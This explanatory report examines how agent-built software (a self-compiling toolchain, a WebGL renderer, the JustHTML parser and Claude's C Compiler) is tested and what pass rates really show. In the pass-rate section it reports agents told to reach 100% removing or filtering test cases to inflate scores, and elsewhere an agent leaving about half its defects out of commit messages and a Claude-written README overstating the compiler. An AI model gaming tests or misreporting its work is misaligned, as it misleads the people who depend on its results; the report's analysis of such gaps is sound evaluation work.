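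In a more detailed test of interpolation, the Fortran code was less precise than the Rust code. The largest difference among 18 values was 3.05 × 10⁻⁸, three times the limit for the workloads, because the Fortran code kept some intermediate results to about 7 digits while the Rust code kept about 16. A copy of the Fortran calculation that used the higher precision throughout matched the Rust version to the last bit. This test has a looser limit of 10⁻⁷, which could hide a real mistake, but the exact match makes that unlikely for these 18 values. If the group had insisted on matching the old output to the last digit, the agents would have had to copy the loss of precision.

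Agreement on these workloads is no evidence about the parts of MESA that the agents didn't port. The equation-of-state module, which relates quantities such as pressure and temperature, shrank from 25,817 lines to 2,940, mainly because the agents left much of it out. The project also didn't include the programs that simulate whole stars. One test connects the new equation of state to the nuclear reactions at a starting temperature of about 6.6 billion kelvin. The table it uses ends at about 160 million kelvin, so the program uses the value at the table's edge. The test can show that the two parts exchange data properly and conserve mass, but not that the physics is right at that temperature.

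### A compiler that reproduces itself

Monperrus wanted TinyMonOS to end up with a compiler, assembler and linker all written by the agent, with no need for a reference implementation. In the meantime, the agent rewrote the kernel in the limited form of C that its own compiler would support, but kept compiling it with GCC, so that any test failure would come from the rewriting and not from the new compiler. The agent also compared its linker's output byte for byte with that of an existing tool.

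Once the old tools were gone, the agent needed a check that required neither a reference nor a list of correct answers. It used the toolchain's own source code in three stages:

1. GCC compiles the source code, producing Stage 1.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code, producing Stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles it again, producing Stage 3.

Stages 2 and 3 must be identical, byte for byte. Stages 1 and 2 contain different instructions because different compilers produced them, but they come from the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. Stage 1 compiles that same source into Stage 2, and Stage 2 compiles it into Stage 3, so Stages 2 and 3 should match. GCC's developers use this check too. According to the *Makefile Targets* page of GCC's manual, the compiler should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled".

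A match means that the toolchain can handle a real program of several thousand lines, its own source, and that it produces the same output for that program whether it was compiled by GCC or by itself. It also means that the toolchain's own code generator, not GCC's, determined the instructions in Stage 2. But the check covers only the parts of C that the toolchain's source uses. If the source never takes the remainder of a very large unsigned number, the compiler can get that operation wrong in every stage and still pass.

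TinyMonOS had this bug. After the toolchain had passed the check, the agent wrote a monster-fighting game that picked moves by dividing a random number and taking the remainder. The compiler treated unsigned numbers as signed, so it read 3,000,000,000 as −1,294,967,296. Dividing that by three leaves a remainder of −1 instead of 0, and position −1 in a list lies before the first item. In the game, a similar mistake produced a garbled move name and absurd damage.

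A compiler can also reproduce itself while mishandling a language feature that its own source code does use. Wheeler (2005) reported such a bug in tcc, a small C compiler. Some x86 instructions can store a small constant in one byte instead of four. To check whether a constant fitted, tcc cut it down to a signed byte, extended the byte to full length and compared the result with the original. For example, −36 is ffffffdc in hexadecimal. Its last byte is dc, which C's rules extend back to ffffffdc, so −36 fits. But code compiled by tcc skipped the extension and compared ffffffdc with 000000dc. Wheeler's short test program printed 1, 0, 1 when compiled by GCC and 1, 1, 0 when compiled by tcc.

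As a result, a copy of tcc compiled by tcc generated instructions that used four bytes where one would do. The longer instructions had the same effect, so this copy worked normally and reproduced itself exactly. In a later dissertation on tampered compilers, Wheeler describes tracking down the bug after a comparison with a copy of tcc compiled by GCC, and only then finding it in tcc's list of known defects. TinyMonOS's check would probably have caught the bug, because its first stage also comes from GCC. Stage 2 would have contained the short instructions and Stage 3 the long ones. Wheeler's comparison also failed for a harmless reason: tcc stored some numbers with two unused bytes that it never set to a fixed value. A mismatch therefore calls for investigation but doesn't prove that the compiler is wrong.

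Goerigk (2000), in *Compiler Verification Revisited*, constructed a malicious compiler that passes standard validation, the self-compilation check and any inspection of its source code. The harmful code exists only in the executable file, which inserts it into every new version of the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had described this attack in 1984. Nobody has suggested that it affects TinyMonOS, whose ordinary bugs are a more practical concern. But Monperrus acknowledges that a self-compiling toolchain always retains something from its first generation.

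### Silent defects and errors that cancel

Monperrus also measured how the agent's mistakes came to light, by having ten other agents read the complete record of the session and list every defect with a quotation as evidence. A script checked the quotations, and a person checked a random sample of the entries. The list contains 113 defects in the system itself, 91 of them in the toolchain. The agent mentioned only 59 of the 113 in its commit messages.

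Of the 113 defects, 45 were silent, meaning they caused wrong output, a hang, corrupted data or a wrong picture but no error message. In one case, the operating system's scripting language returned 0 for every addition of whole numbers, so a loop that counted upwards never ended. The agent noticed because a test checked for the line "x = 14", which never appeared.

The agent ran its four scripted oracles 125 times:

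| Oracle | Runs | Failures | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 small C programs | 64 | 8 | 5 |
| Start and use the whole system | 51 | 15 | 4 |
| Play the game | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Compare Stages 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 23 | 10 |

The whole-system test failed about twice as often as the small programs did and caught defects that they couldn't. For instance, the boot loader used an assembler command for storing 64-bit numbers that none of the small programs used, and a defect in handling it stopped the machine before it reached the kernel. Fourteen of the 23 failures came while the agent was switching the build from the old tools to its own.

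The comparison of Stages 2 and 3 passed both times. Getting the toolchain to compile its own source code was more useful than the comparison, because the agent had to add features that the kernel had never used, such as multidimensional arrays.

One defect escaped a test that seemed to cover it. A program finds an item in an array by multiplying the item's position by the size of each item. The agent's assembler left the size out of one form of the multiplication instruction, so programs calculated the wrong address. The test wrote values to an array and read them back, and it passed because it wrote and read each value at the same wrong address.

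The bug appeared when a program had to read its command-line arguments from an array that Linux had written. Linux had put the arguments in the right place, but the program looked in the wrong one and couldn't open its input file. Monperrus concludes that a test in which the same code writes and reads the data shows only that the code is consistent with itself. In a kernel compiled entirely by CCC, a mistake in how data is arranged can be cancelled by the same mistake in the code that reads it. This can't happen when GCC-compiled code reads the data, which is an advantage of compiling part of the kernel with GCC.

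The study found another 12 defects in the oracles. One of the small C programs had no expected result, so the test runner skipped it. Some of the agent's improvised commands printed "IDENTICAL" even though an earlier step had failed, and the agent was misled until it noticed an error directly above the success message. In another case, a working system appeared to fail because a script was waiting for its opening message, which the emulator had discarded because it arrived before the script connected. The agent first had to work out that the test was at fault. The agent never strengthened the array test, even after finding out why it had passed.

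### Limits of a reference

The kernel method depended on an unusually good reference. Linux's developers have compiled their kernel with GCC for decades, so when a mixed kernel failed, Carlini could be almost certain that CCC was at fault. Most new programs have no such reference. Nothing else behaves exactly like TinyMonOS, so the agent had to write the expected output itself. An agent that misunderstands what a program should do can make the same mistake in both the program and its test.

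When a reference does exist, an agent that has to match it will copy its faults, and a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both programs make. Shared mistakes are more common than one might expect. Wheeler cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written separately to do the same job did not make errors independently. Agents may be even less independent of a reference such as GCC, since their models were trained on published code, including compilers. Sharing GCC's faults is less of a drawback for CCC, because Carlini wanted compatibility with GCC, but it makes agreement between the two weaker evidence that either follows the C standard.

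Even with a perfect reference, matching output shows that a program is correct only on the inputs that somebody tried. A kernel can start without running most of its code, such as drivers for hardware that the machine doesn't have. After CCC's release, the compiler researcher John Regehr published fixes for several miscompilations in it. One bug affected negative unsigned constants, so CCC could treat −8u as −8, although C defines it as 4,294,967,288 in 32 bits. Random program generators can find more such bugs by supplying inputs that no agent has worked on.

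## What a pass rate measures

A pass rate is the fraction of tests run that a program passes. CCC passed 99% of the tests in most compiler suites and still contained the miscompilations that Regehr fixed. Whether a pass rate also estimates the chance that the program will handle a new input depends on where the tests came from and how the developers used the results.

### When a pass rate is a prediction

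A pass rate is a good estimate of the chance that a program will handle a new input correctly if the tests are a random sample of the inputs users will supply, and if nobody used them while developing the program. If some failures matter more than others, the important cases also have to count for more. Under these conditions, a program that passes 990 of 1,000 tests probably handles between 98.2% and 99.5% of new inputs. If a program passes all n tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of new inputs. If c-testsuite met these conditions, jcc's perfect score on its 220 cases would let us be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1.4% of C programs.

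A suite used to guide agents meets none of these conditions, so that conclusion would be wrong. Tests that are good for debugging tend to be unlike real inputs. The c-testsuite cases, for example, are short, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find, while a real program combines many features in ways that no test author thought of.

The mismatch can also make a program look worse than it is. lxml is one of the most popular Python libraries for reading HTML, but it passes only 5 of 1,743 cases from html5lib-tests, the main public suite for HTML parsers, according to a comparison published with a rival parser, JustHTML. Many of those cases contain badly broken HTML, which a parser must interpret exactly as the standard requires in order to pass.

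Developing a program against the tests breaks the second condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new compiler handles 60% of the tests and 60% of all other programs. Agents work on the failures until every test passes. If half of their repairs fix the underlying fault and the other half fix only the case in the test, the pass rate rises to 100%, but the compiler handles only about 80% of other programs. Cursor avoided this problem in its SQLite rebuild by withholding the test suite from the agents. jcc passed 61 of 100 random programs at first and 93 of the same 100 after repairs. Only the first figure estimates how the compiler, as it was when tested, would do on another 100 random programs.

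Most suites count every test equally, regardless of its importance. swift-justhtml (2026), an HTML parser for Apple's Swift language, has a published score of 8,953 out of 8,953. Of these tests, 6,810 cover the first step of parsing, which splits the text into tags, and 1,831 cover the second, which arranges the tags into a tree. Most users only want the tree, but a parser that built half of the trees wrongly and passed everything else would still score about 90%. An agent working through a list of failures also raises its score by the same amount whether the test it fixes covers a common feature or an obscure one.

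### Rare defects in large projects

Even a very low failure rate can matter in a large project. Suppose that a defect in a compiler affects a fraction q of all source files, and that whether it affects one file is independent of whether it affects another. In a project of N files, the chance of at least one bad file is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

The numbers below are invented, for a project of 2,844 files:

| The defect affects one file in | Chance that the project meets it |
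|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of compiling every file in this project correctly, the compiler must fail on no more than about one file in 55,000. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low, a developer would have to compile about 166,000 randomly chosen files without a failure. No suite used for the main builds provides such evidence.

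The independence assumption is unrealistic because files in one project share headers, macros and programmers' habits. If a defect that affects one file in 10,000 always hit files ten at a time, the average number of bad files would stay the same, but a project's chance of meeting the defect would fall from 25% to about 3%, and a project that did meet it would have ten bad files. So a compiler may handle several large projects perfectly and fail badly on the next.

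CCC's results show that a test suite's pass rate poorly predicts the share of a program's files that a compiler will compile correctly. If CCC had failed on one kernel file in 100, it would have had almost no chance of building a working Linux kernel. CCC built one because Carlini's agents had fixed whatever the kernel needed.

### Correctness and completeness

A program is correct if what it implements behaves as it should, and complete if it implements everything required. A pass rate combines correctness and completeness in one number, so a database engine that lacks a tenth of the query language and one that supports all of it but gives wrong answers a tenth of the time could both score 90%. Users of the first engine usually get an error message and can avoid the missing features, while users of the second may never notice that an answer is wrong.

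A program can pass its whole test suite and still be incomplete. For example, kiankyars's database engine passed all its own tests but couldn't run subqueries. Tests can also pass without checking whether a program's output is correct. With Genesis, Huang and colleagues also developed EvoX Compiler, which merges and compiles numerical programs. Some of its tests replace the real hardware software with a stand-in that returns only zeros. These tests check that the compiler waits for each job to finish and cleans up afterwards, so they can pass even though every number returned is meaningless. The group therefore checks the numbers in separate tests, but the total of 7,511 passes counts both kinds equally.

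### What goes into the fraction

The same results can give different pass rates depending on whether files or checks are counted. Bun's test suite has 4,174 files containing 1,386,826 checks. If 40 checks failed, each in a different file, the pass rate would be 99.0% by file and 99.997% by check.

Pass rates are usually calculated without skipped tests. EvoX Compiler reported 7,511 passes and no failures, but also 77 skipped tests and four "expected failures", which are tests that the developers already know will fail. Counting all of these in the total would lower the pass rate from 100% to 98.9%. Developers can also exclude a failure by declaring it out of scope. jcc scored 89% on the LLVM cases, but would have scored 100% without the four that need unsupported extensions.

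Huang and colleagues published an unusually full record of a pass rate whose denominator changed. They had new agents continue a separate version of jcc that agents using the model GLM 5.2 had written, once with GLM 5.2 and once with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They told both groups to "achieve 100% pass rate". At the start, the compiler passed 1,558 of 1,870 LLVM test programs, or 83%. An audit then found that the test runner had wrongly rejected 190 programs because of a stray line break in the comparison. Counting those as passes raises the rate to 93%.

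The DeepSeek agents also removed 50 cases from the list and passed all of the remaining 1,820. Some removals were reasonable, since two of the files were helper programs and two cases were for a different type of processor. Others, such as the removal of seven cases that used integers of arbitrary length, are harder to justify if the aim is a complete compiler. The GLM agents applied their own filters, kept 1,448 cases and passed 1,445. Their 99.8% and DeepSeek's 100% therefore don't show which compiler is better. More than half of DeepSeek's rise from 83% to 100% came from correcting the test runner rather than the compiler.

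### The WebGL renderer

The WebGL renderer built under Genesis achieved a 99.9% pass rate under strict counting rules. WebGL normally uses a computer's graphics chip, but this version calculates every pixel in ordinary code. Huang and colleagues used the same list of test pages each time, and in the final run no page timed out and no subtest was skipped. They also checked that the agents' renderer was active on every page, because the browser's own WebGL could otherwise have passed the tests instead.

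| Full run | WebGL 1 (835 pages) | WebGL 2 (1,184 pages) | Total passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 824 | 1,130 | 1,954 | 96.8% |
| Second | 832 | 1,164 | 1,996 | 98.9% |
| Third | 833 | 1,182 | 2,015 | 99.8% |
| Final | 833 | 1,184 | 2,017 | 99.9% |

Between the first two runs, the WebGL 2 total rose by 34 because agents repaired 39 pages but broke five others. The total doesn't show the breakage, and the group found it only because it compared the runs page by page on a fixed list. If the agents had been free to drop pages, as they were in the compiler experiment, they might have dropped some of the five instead of repairing them.

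The last two repairs look general enough to help pages outside the suite. In the first, the renderer had been checking whether a texture was ready to receive an image before checking whether the page was allowed to use that image. An agent reversed the order at all six places where images enter the renderer. The second repair stopped the renderer from losing precision in 16-bit PNG images.

Two pages still fail. One tests almost transparent colours and passes 81 of its 85 subtests. The other tests names containing double underscores in shaders, the small programs that calculate how a scene looks, and passes one of its three subtests. The browser's own WebGL failed both pages in the same way, so they are poor evidence against the agents' renderer, though Huang and colleagues rightly left them in the total.

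The renderer scored much lower on whole scenes than on conformance pages. The group compared its pictures with reference images for scenes from three.js and Babylon.js, two JavaScript libraries for 3D graphics. The renderer passed 16 of 38 selected three.js scenes and 13 of 16 from Babylon.js. A conformance page usually checks a few specific calls, while a scene combines lighting, textures and movement, and a small mistake in any of them can change the picture.

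A three.js scene passed only if fewer than 0.1% of its pixels differed noticeably from the reference, so the 16 passes out of 38 don't show that most scenes were unusable. In 12 of the 22 failures, fewer than 1% of pixels differed. In another three, the browser's own WebGL was also far from the reference image, so the reference was probably unsuitable. But some of the small differences were real errors. In a scene with many moving copies of one object, 0.27% of the renderer's pixels were wrong, compared with 0.03% for the browser's own WebGL. The conformance suite results are good evidence that the renderer follows the interface, but weaker evidence that a finished scene will look right.

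### JustHTML

A perfect score means more for JustHTML, an HTML parser written in Python. Its developer, Emil Stenström, worked with coding agents in his spare time over a couple of months, made all the commits himself and reviewed the code. According to Willison, JustHTML passed more than 9,200 html5lib tests. Stenström writes in Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* that his first version went from passing under 1% of the tests to passing 100%, but ran three times slower than the html5lib parser, which was already considered slow. He started over, told the agent to consult html5ever, a fast parser written in Rust, and reached 100% again.

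The main reason to trust the score is that the HTML standard gives an algorithm for turning any text into a tree, however broken the text is, so every input has one right answer. One test consists of `<b><p></b></i>`, which opens bold text, opens a paragraph, closes the bold text, and then closes italics that were never opened. The standard specifies how to split the bold text at the edge of the paragraph, and the test compares the whole tree. Test authors can therefore work through the algorithm branch by branch, whereas they cannot cover every way of combining features in a C program.

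The parser is also small, at about 3,000 lines, so Stenström could measure how much of it the tests ran. He found that they never ran large parts of the code. Since he believed the suite covered everything important, he had the agent delete those parts, which cut one component from 786 lines to 453 and made the parser faster. If the suite is incomplete, though, the agent may delete code that handles a real case, and the remaining program will look better tested than before. Even when tests run every line, the code can still give wrong results for inputs they don't include.

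In *JustHTML*, a later reply to critics, Stenström describes the suite as testing the specification "(almost) completely". Browser results provide some support for this. In a run published with JustHTML in December 2025, Chromium passed 1,763 of 1,770 tree tests, WebKit 1,741 and Firefox 1,727. So programs that handle the real web also do very well on the suite, although a parser that copied Chromium perfectly would fail seven tests.

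The tests still steered the agent, and it wrote some early code to match them. Stenström found that early versions contained nested conditions that exactly mirrored some of the test data, but he saw no sign of this in later versions. He could not have learned this from the pass rate, because code that recognises a test passes it just as code that implements the standard does.

After deleting the untested code, Stenström worried that he had removed too much and had the agent write a fuzzer to generate broken pages. The fuzzer crashed the parser, and the agent fixed each crash and added a test for it. JustHTML then handled three million generated pages without a crash or a hang. These pages weren't in the suite, so the result was new evidence, but the fuzzer didn't check whether the parse trees were correct.

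It also missed a crash. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-v7cf-c9rm-wm3j* (2026) reported in March that about 1,000 nested `<div>` tags, or 11 kilobytes of text, could crash every version up to 1.9.1. One of the parser's functions called itself once for each level of nesting, and Python stops such calls at about 1,000. The excerpt of the fuzzer that Stenström published generates between 1 and 20 elements at the top level of a page, which may be why it never nested tags deeply enough to cause the crash. The faulty function was part of the support for `<selectedcontent>`, a new HTML feature that entered the test suite as he was approaching 100%. He had added that support with a couple of requests to the model.

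Ports of JustHTML to other languages had their own bugs. In March 2026, the Swift port's developer fixed a bug that removed the address from any link written with spaces around the equals sign, as in `<a href = "http://example.com">`. The html5lib suite had presumably missed the problem, because the same release added the project's own regression tests to the test runner. An OCaml port passes all 8,888 tests in html5rw's *HTML5 Parser Test Suite*, but fuzzing showed that some documents changed when the library wrote them out and read them back in. After repairs, 86 of 104 saved problem files passed this round-trip check, according to notes on Tangled, a code-hosting site. Some of the other 18 may not be bugs, because the HTML standard allows some trees that can't be written out and read back unchanged.

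The suite also lags behind the standard. According to JustHTML's *Releases*, version 1.4.0 changed how the library writes certain characters to match a change in the standard and in browsers that the tests didn't yet cover. A library that ignored the change would have kept its perfect score.

By November 2026, JustHTML still scored 100%, but on a different set of tests. According to Friendly Bit's *JustHTML 3.0.0*, Stenström had merged the two parsing steps into one. The new parser no longer produces the intermediate list of tags that thousands of the old tests inspected, which is probably why the total has fallen to 3,464. The current tests include 1,791 tree tests, which check the result most users want, so the smaller suite is not necessarily weaker for them. Mozilla's support website now uses the library, according to JustHTML's package page.

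Mozilla and most other users need more than a parser. JustHTML also removes dangerous code from pages and converts them to Markdown, a simple text format. Most of its security advisories on GitLab concern these functions, which the html5lib tree tests don't cover. In versions up to 1.21.0, for example, an attacker could put a blank line inside displayed code, and the text after it could become live HTML when a program rendered the Markdown.

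## The C compiler on real programs: Linux, SQLite and standard benchmarks

Anthropic published CCC's source code with the announcement in February 2026, and within hours outsiders were compiling their own programs with it. They could check what the GCC torture tests mostly leave out: whether the compiler works on other people's machines, whether it reports errors in code, and how fast the programs it compiles run.

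### The claims and the published limits

Carlini claimed that CCC had a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture tests, and could build a Linux 6.9 kernel that starts on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. Carlini said it could also compile the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU, and could compile and run Doom, a 1993 game that programmers often try on new systems.

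He listed the compiler's limits in the same post. GCC had to compile the kernel's 16-bit start-up code on x86, and the demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker. CCC could not build every project and was not ready to replace an established compiler. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produced less efficient code than GCC does with optimisation switched off.

The repository's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, makes broader claims. A copy from April 2026 lists 16 projects that it says compile and pass their tests using CCC's own assembler and linker, including PostgreSQL with all 237 of its regression tests. It says over 150 more projects build. It also calls CCC a drop-in replacement for GCC, which contradicts Carlini. The only paragraph written by a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims. The agents had also worked directly on several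 of the listed projects, so success on these doesn't predict how CCC will do on new ones.

FFmpeg's developers have written many functions in both C and faster assembly, and a tool called checkasm compares the two versions. According to the README, all 7,331 checkasm tests passed on x86 and ARM. This result is more informative than most because the assembly versions don't go through CCC's C compiler, so a mistake in compiling the C version would usually show up as a difference. The tests can't reveal mistakes in the many functions that exist only in C.

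### The Linux kernel

Three days after the announcement, a blogger called Harshanu tried to build the same version of Linux for x86. In *CCC vs GCC*, Harshanu reports that CCC compiled all 2,844 C files with 96 warnings and no errors. The linker then stopped with about 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. GCC built the same kernel on an identical virtual machine.

This looks like a refutation of Carlini's claim, but the two builds used different tools:

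| | Carlini's demonstration | *CCC vs GCC* |
|---|---|---|
| C files | CCC | CCC |
| 16-bit start-up code on x86 | GCC | GCC |
| Assembler for CCC's output | GCC's | CCC's own |
| Linker | GCC's | Probably the same one GCC uses |
| Result | Kernel starts | Kernel doesn't link |

The assembler in the second column follows from how Harshanu built CCC. According to the README, CCC uses its own assembler and linker unless it is built with the options gcc_assembler and gcc_linker. Harshanu switched on only gcc_m16, the option for the 16-bit code. A small script sent the kernel's separate assembly files to GCC and the C files to CCC.

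It is less certain which linker the build used. The Linux kernel documentation's *Building Linux with Clang/LLVM* explains that a developer can replace the kernel's compiler by setting the CC option, and that the linker has a separate option. Harshanu mentions replacing only the compiler, so the build probably called the usual GNU linker, which GCC also uses.

The errors also suggest that the fault was in the assembler. They were "undefined references", which occur when an object file refers to a name that the linker can't find in any file. According to Harshanu, some concerned the jump table, which lists places where Linux can switch rarely used checks on and off while it runs, and the others concerned the table of functions that loadable drivers may call. Linux's developers write the entries for both tables as assembly embedded in C code. A compiler fills in a few names and copies the rest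 into its output, which the assembler must then turn into a correct object file. GCC's assembler evidently did this with CCC's output in Carlini's demonstration.

Both results are therefore probably right. CCC's compiler could produce a working kernel with GCC's assembler, but not yet with CCC's own. The README lists 16 projects built with the standalone tools, and Linux isn't among them. This is still an inference, because Carlini kept having Claude change CCC after the announcement, so he and Harshanu may have used different versions. Repeating Harshanu's build with gcc_assembler switched on would test it.

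Harshanu's conclusion that CCC cannot produce the final kernel is too strong. Harshanu also treats the failure as an example of how hard linkers are to write, but if the build used the GNU linker, CCC's linker was not involved.

Harshanu also counts the 2,844 files as evidence that CCC is correct. In *Claude's C Compiler vs. GCC*, unchar1's Hacker News thread about the test, the commenter josephcsible rightly objected that the compiler could have produced garbage for much of the kernel without reporting an error. Harshanu's kernel never ran, so the test doesn't show whether CCC translated the files correctly. Carlini's kernel did start, which is much better evidence, but only for the code that runs at startup. Another commenter noted that the repository documented a successful start only on RISC-V, so readers have to rely on Carlini's account for x86 and ARM.

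### Hello world

Within hours of CCC's release, a user opened the first issue in its repository, titled "Hello world does not compile". The user had tried the README's example on new installations of Fedora and Ubuntu Linux, and CCC stopped because it could not find the header files stddef.h and stdarg.h. The issue had more than 200 comments by the time Harshanu wrote about it three days later.

Header files contain declarations that C programs need. Most come with the operating system, but these two normally come with the compiler, and CCC uses GCC's copies. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) traced the failure to the fixed list of folders where CCC looked for them. The list covered GCC versions 10 to 14, but Fedora 43 and other recent systems come with version 15 or later and keep the files in a folder with a different number.

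figitaki proposed adding folders for versions 15 and 16, and acknowledged that detecting the installed version would be more robust. Another user's system had GCC 14, but in a folder whose name differed in another way, so a longer list of version numbers would not have helped. On 30 April 2026, almost three months after figitaki wrote the fix, Anthropic had still not merged it. The instructions for LCCC, a modified version of CCC, also tell users to install GCC for these headers, according to LCCC's *Getting Started*.

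No one with GCC 14 in the usual place would have noticed the bug. Harshanu had version 14.2, so the tests of Linux and SQLite could go ahead. The failure is therefore poor evidence about how well CCC compiles C. It does illustrate a limit of pass rates, which describe a program only on the machine where the tests ran. The agents presumably worked in containers with a version of GCC on the list, so CCC could pass thousands of tests there and still fail on the simplest program elsewhere.

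### Faulty programs that compile

A compiler should also reject code that breaks the rules of the language. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* describes an experiment with six faulty programs. GCC gave an error or a warning for each one. CCC caught a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable, but compiled these four without a word:

- a program that stores a piece of text in an integer variable
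- a program that passes three arguments to a function that takes two
- a function with no return type
- a program that gives the same global variable two different starting values

The C standard requires a compiler to report at least the first three. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an article on the processor design website Chips and Cheese, describes another case in which GCC rejected code with incompatible types but CCC compiled it.

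CCC's tests help to explain this gap. The integration tests check only a program's output and exit code, and cannot specify that a program should fail to compile. The GCC torture tests also consist mainly of valid programs. An agent choosing its next job from a list of failures would therefore rarely have seen one caused by a missing error message, and a compiler with no type checks could have scored just as well. The clean compilation of 2,844 kernel files is also less impressive because CCC does not report some mistakes that GCC would have reported.

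CCC also ignores any compiler option it doesn't recognise, so that existing build systems keep working. This can affect valid programs, because if a project depends on an option that changes how its code behaves, the build may succeed even though CCC has ignored that option.

According to the README, CCC also accepts the keyword _Atomic but ignores its meaning. Programmers use this keyword so that several threads (parts of a program running at the same time) can safely change the same data. Suppose a counter stands at 5 and two threads each add one. With _Atomic, the result must be 7. If CCC treats the counter as an ordinary number, both threads may read 5 and write back 6. Tests can miss this error because it never occurs with one thread and may occur only occasionally with two.

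In the same experiment, CCC did well on valid code without such traps. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* compares the two compilers on about a dozen C features, including functions with a variable number of arguments, special floating-point values such as infinity, and several additions from the 2011 standard. The programs printed the same results with both compilers. CCC also rejected a program containing a false assertion that the standard requires the compiler to check.

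### SQLite

Harshanu chose SQLite as the main test of running speed because its developers publish it as one large C file with few dependencies. The benchmark ran 42 database operations on a table of 100,000 rows and another of 10,000, including inserting, sorting and updating rows and joining the two tables.

| | GCC, unoptimised | GCC, -O2 | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compile SQLite | 64.6 s | 7 min 23 s | 87 s |
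| Memory used to compile | 272 MB | 370 MB | 1,616 MB |
| Size of the program | 1.55 MB | 1.40 MB | 4.27 MB |
| Time to run the benchmark | 10.3 s | 6.1 s | 2 h 6 min |

(-O2 is the usual optimisation setting for finished software.)

Harshanu reports that the CCC build of SQLite gave the same query results as the GCC build and passed five further tests, including ones for missing values, Unicode text and very large integers. The Hacker News commenter teraflop read the benchmark script and found that it checked only whether the program crashed, not its results. The README supports Harshanu's account by listing SQLite among the projects whose own tests pass, but Claude wrote that list.

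CCC produced the same file with optimisation off as with -O2. It runs all 15 of its optimisation steps whatever level the user requests, as the README from April confirms.

With CCC, running a torture test at several optimisation levels, as GCC's developers do, only repeats the first run. If a harness counts the runs separately, one correct translation adds several passes to the total, which affects what CCC's pass rate means. Carlini doesn't say how he counted the runs.

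### One query that took two hours

Two hours against ten seconds makes CCC's version 737 times slower, but nearly all of the difference comes from a single query:

| Operation | GCC, unoptimised | CCC | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find rows whose value is not in the second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 times |
| Join the two tables and group the results | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 times |
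| Find rows whose value is in the second table | 0.020 s | 15.5 s | 777 times |
| Group and sort one table | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 times |
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 times |

The first three operations account for 7,500 of the 7,518 seconds of processor time that CCC's version used. The other 39 took roughly 18 seconds, compared with just under 10 for unoptimised GCC. (The comparison is rough, because the times for single queries may include some waiting.)

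Harshanu explains the slowest query as follows. For each of about 100,000 rows in the first table, SQLite goes through about 10,000 rows in the second, which makes a billion steps. CCC's code takes about four times as long per step because it moves data around needlessly. The code is also too large to fit in the processor's fast memory, which makes it another two to three times slower. Over a billion steps, these delays are supposed to add up to a 158,000-fold slowdown.

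It can't. Say that a step takes t seconds with GCC and kt seconds with CCC. For n steps, the slowdown is

nkt / nt = k

Harshanu's two factors give a k of between 8 and 12 however many steps the query takes, because the number of steps cancels out. Several Hacker News commenters made the same objection.

The GCC build of SQLite must have finished in fewer than a billion steps. It ran for 0.047 seconds, so a billion steps would have meant 21 billion per second. A processor core completes only a few billion cycles per second, and each SQLite step takes many instructions.

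The list of values in the second table doesn't depend on which row of the first table SQLite is checking, so SQLite can fetch the list once, store it in sorted form and look up each row's value in it. Finding a value among 10,000 sorted ones takes about 14 comparisons, so the whole query needs around 1.4 million comparisons, which is quite possible in 0.047 seconds.

CCC's version probably missed this shortcut or carried it out wrongly. In *Reporting performance issue*, a SQLite user forum discussion of other slow queries, one commenter wrote that "it's hard to be 1000x slower unless you miss a really good shortcut".

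CCC's version may have been so slow because it fetched and sorted the list again for each of the 100,000 rows. GCC's version stores 10,000 values and looks up 100,000, for a total of 110,000 operations. CCC's would store a billion values, about 9,000 times as many operations. Each would have to be only about 17 times slower to produce the measured result, not far above Harshanu's estimate of 8 to 12. If CCC's version instead compared every row with every other, it would make about 700 times as many comparisons as GCC's. Each comparison would then have to be over 200 times slower, which is far more than any other measurement of CCC suggests.

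That guess doesn't explain why the nearly identical "is in" query was so much faster, and nobody appears to have published a confirmed diagnosis. SQLite's EXPLAIN command prints the steps it plans for a query. If the two versions of SQLite printed different steps, CCC would have mistranslated the code that makes the plan; otherwise, the fault would be in the code that carries it out. Harshanu could not easily inspect the running program because CCC had left out its function names and a debugger could not follow the calls between functions.

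teraflop suspected a miscompilation. If that is correct, this is a kind that comparing outputs can't catch. A database that sorts the same list 100,000 times still gives the right answer, and a test would notice only if it had a time limit.

### Ordinary slowness and SPEC

The SQLite total is a poor measure of how slow programs compiled with CCC usually are. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran used a small program that simulates Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The main test ran one for 47,176,871 steps. Harshanu also wrote a short program with 32 variables to show CCC's main weakness.

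| Program | GCC, unoptimised | GCC, -O2 | CCC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine simulator | 0.425 s | 0.138 s | 0.380 s | Gnanasekaran |
| Program with 32 variables | 2.026 s | 0.207 s | 8.604 s | *CCC vs GCC* |

The simulator ran faster when compiled with CCC than with unoptimised GCC, so Carlini's statement that CCC's code is less efficient than unoptimised GCC's is not true of every program. The program with many variables ran four times slower with CCC than with unoptimised GCC, and over 40 times slower than with GCC at -O2.

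The difference lies in where the compilers keep values. A processor works fastest with values in its registers, and an x86 processor has 16 for general use. GCC with optimisation keeps values there as long as it can, so a function that adds two numbers needs one instruction for the sum and one to return. CCC's code first copies both numbers from registers to the stack, a working area in memory, and then loads them back to add them. Unoptimised GCC does something similar, which is why the two are sometimes close, but CCC's code often also copies values from one place on the stack to another. This copying increases with the number of variables in a function, and SQLite's central function has over 100.

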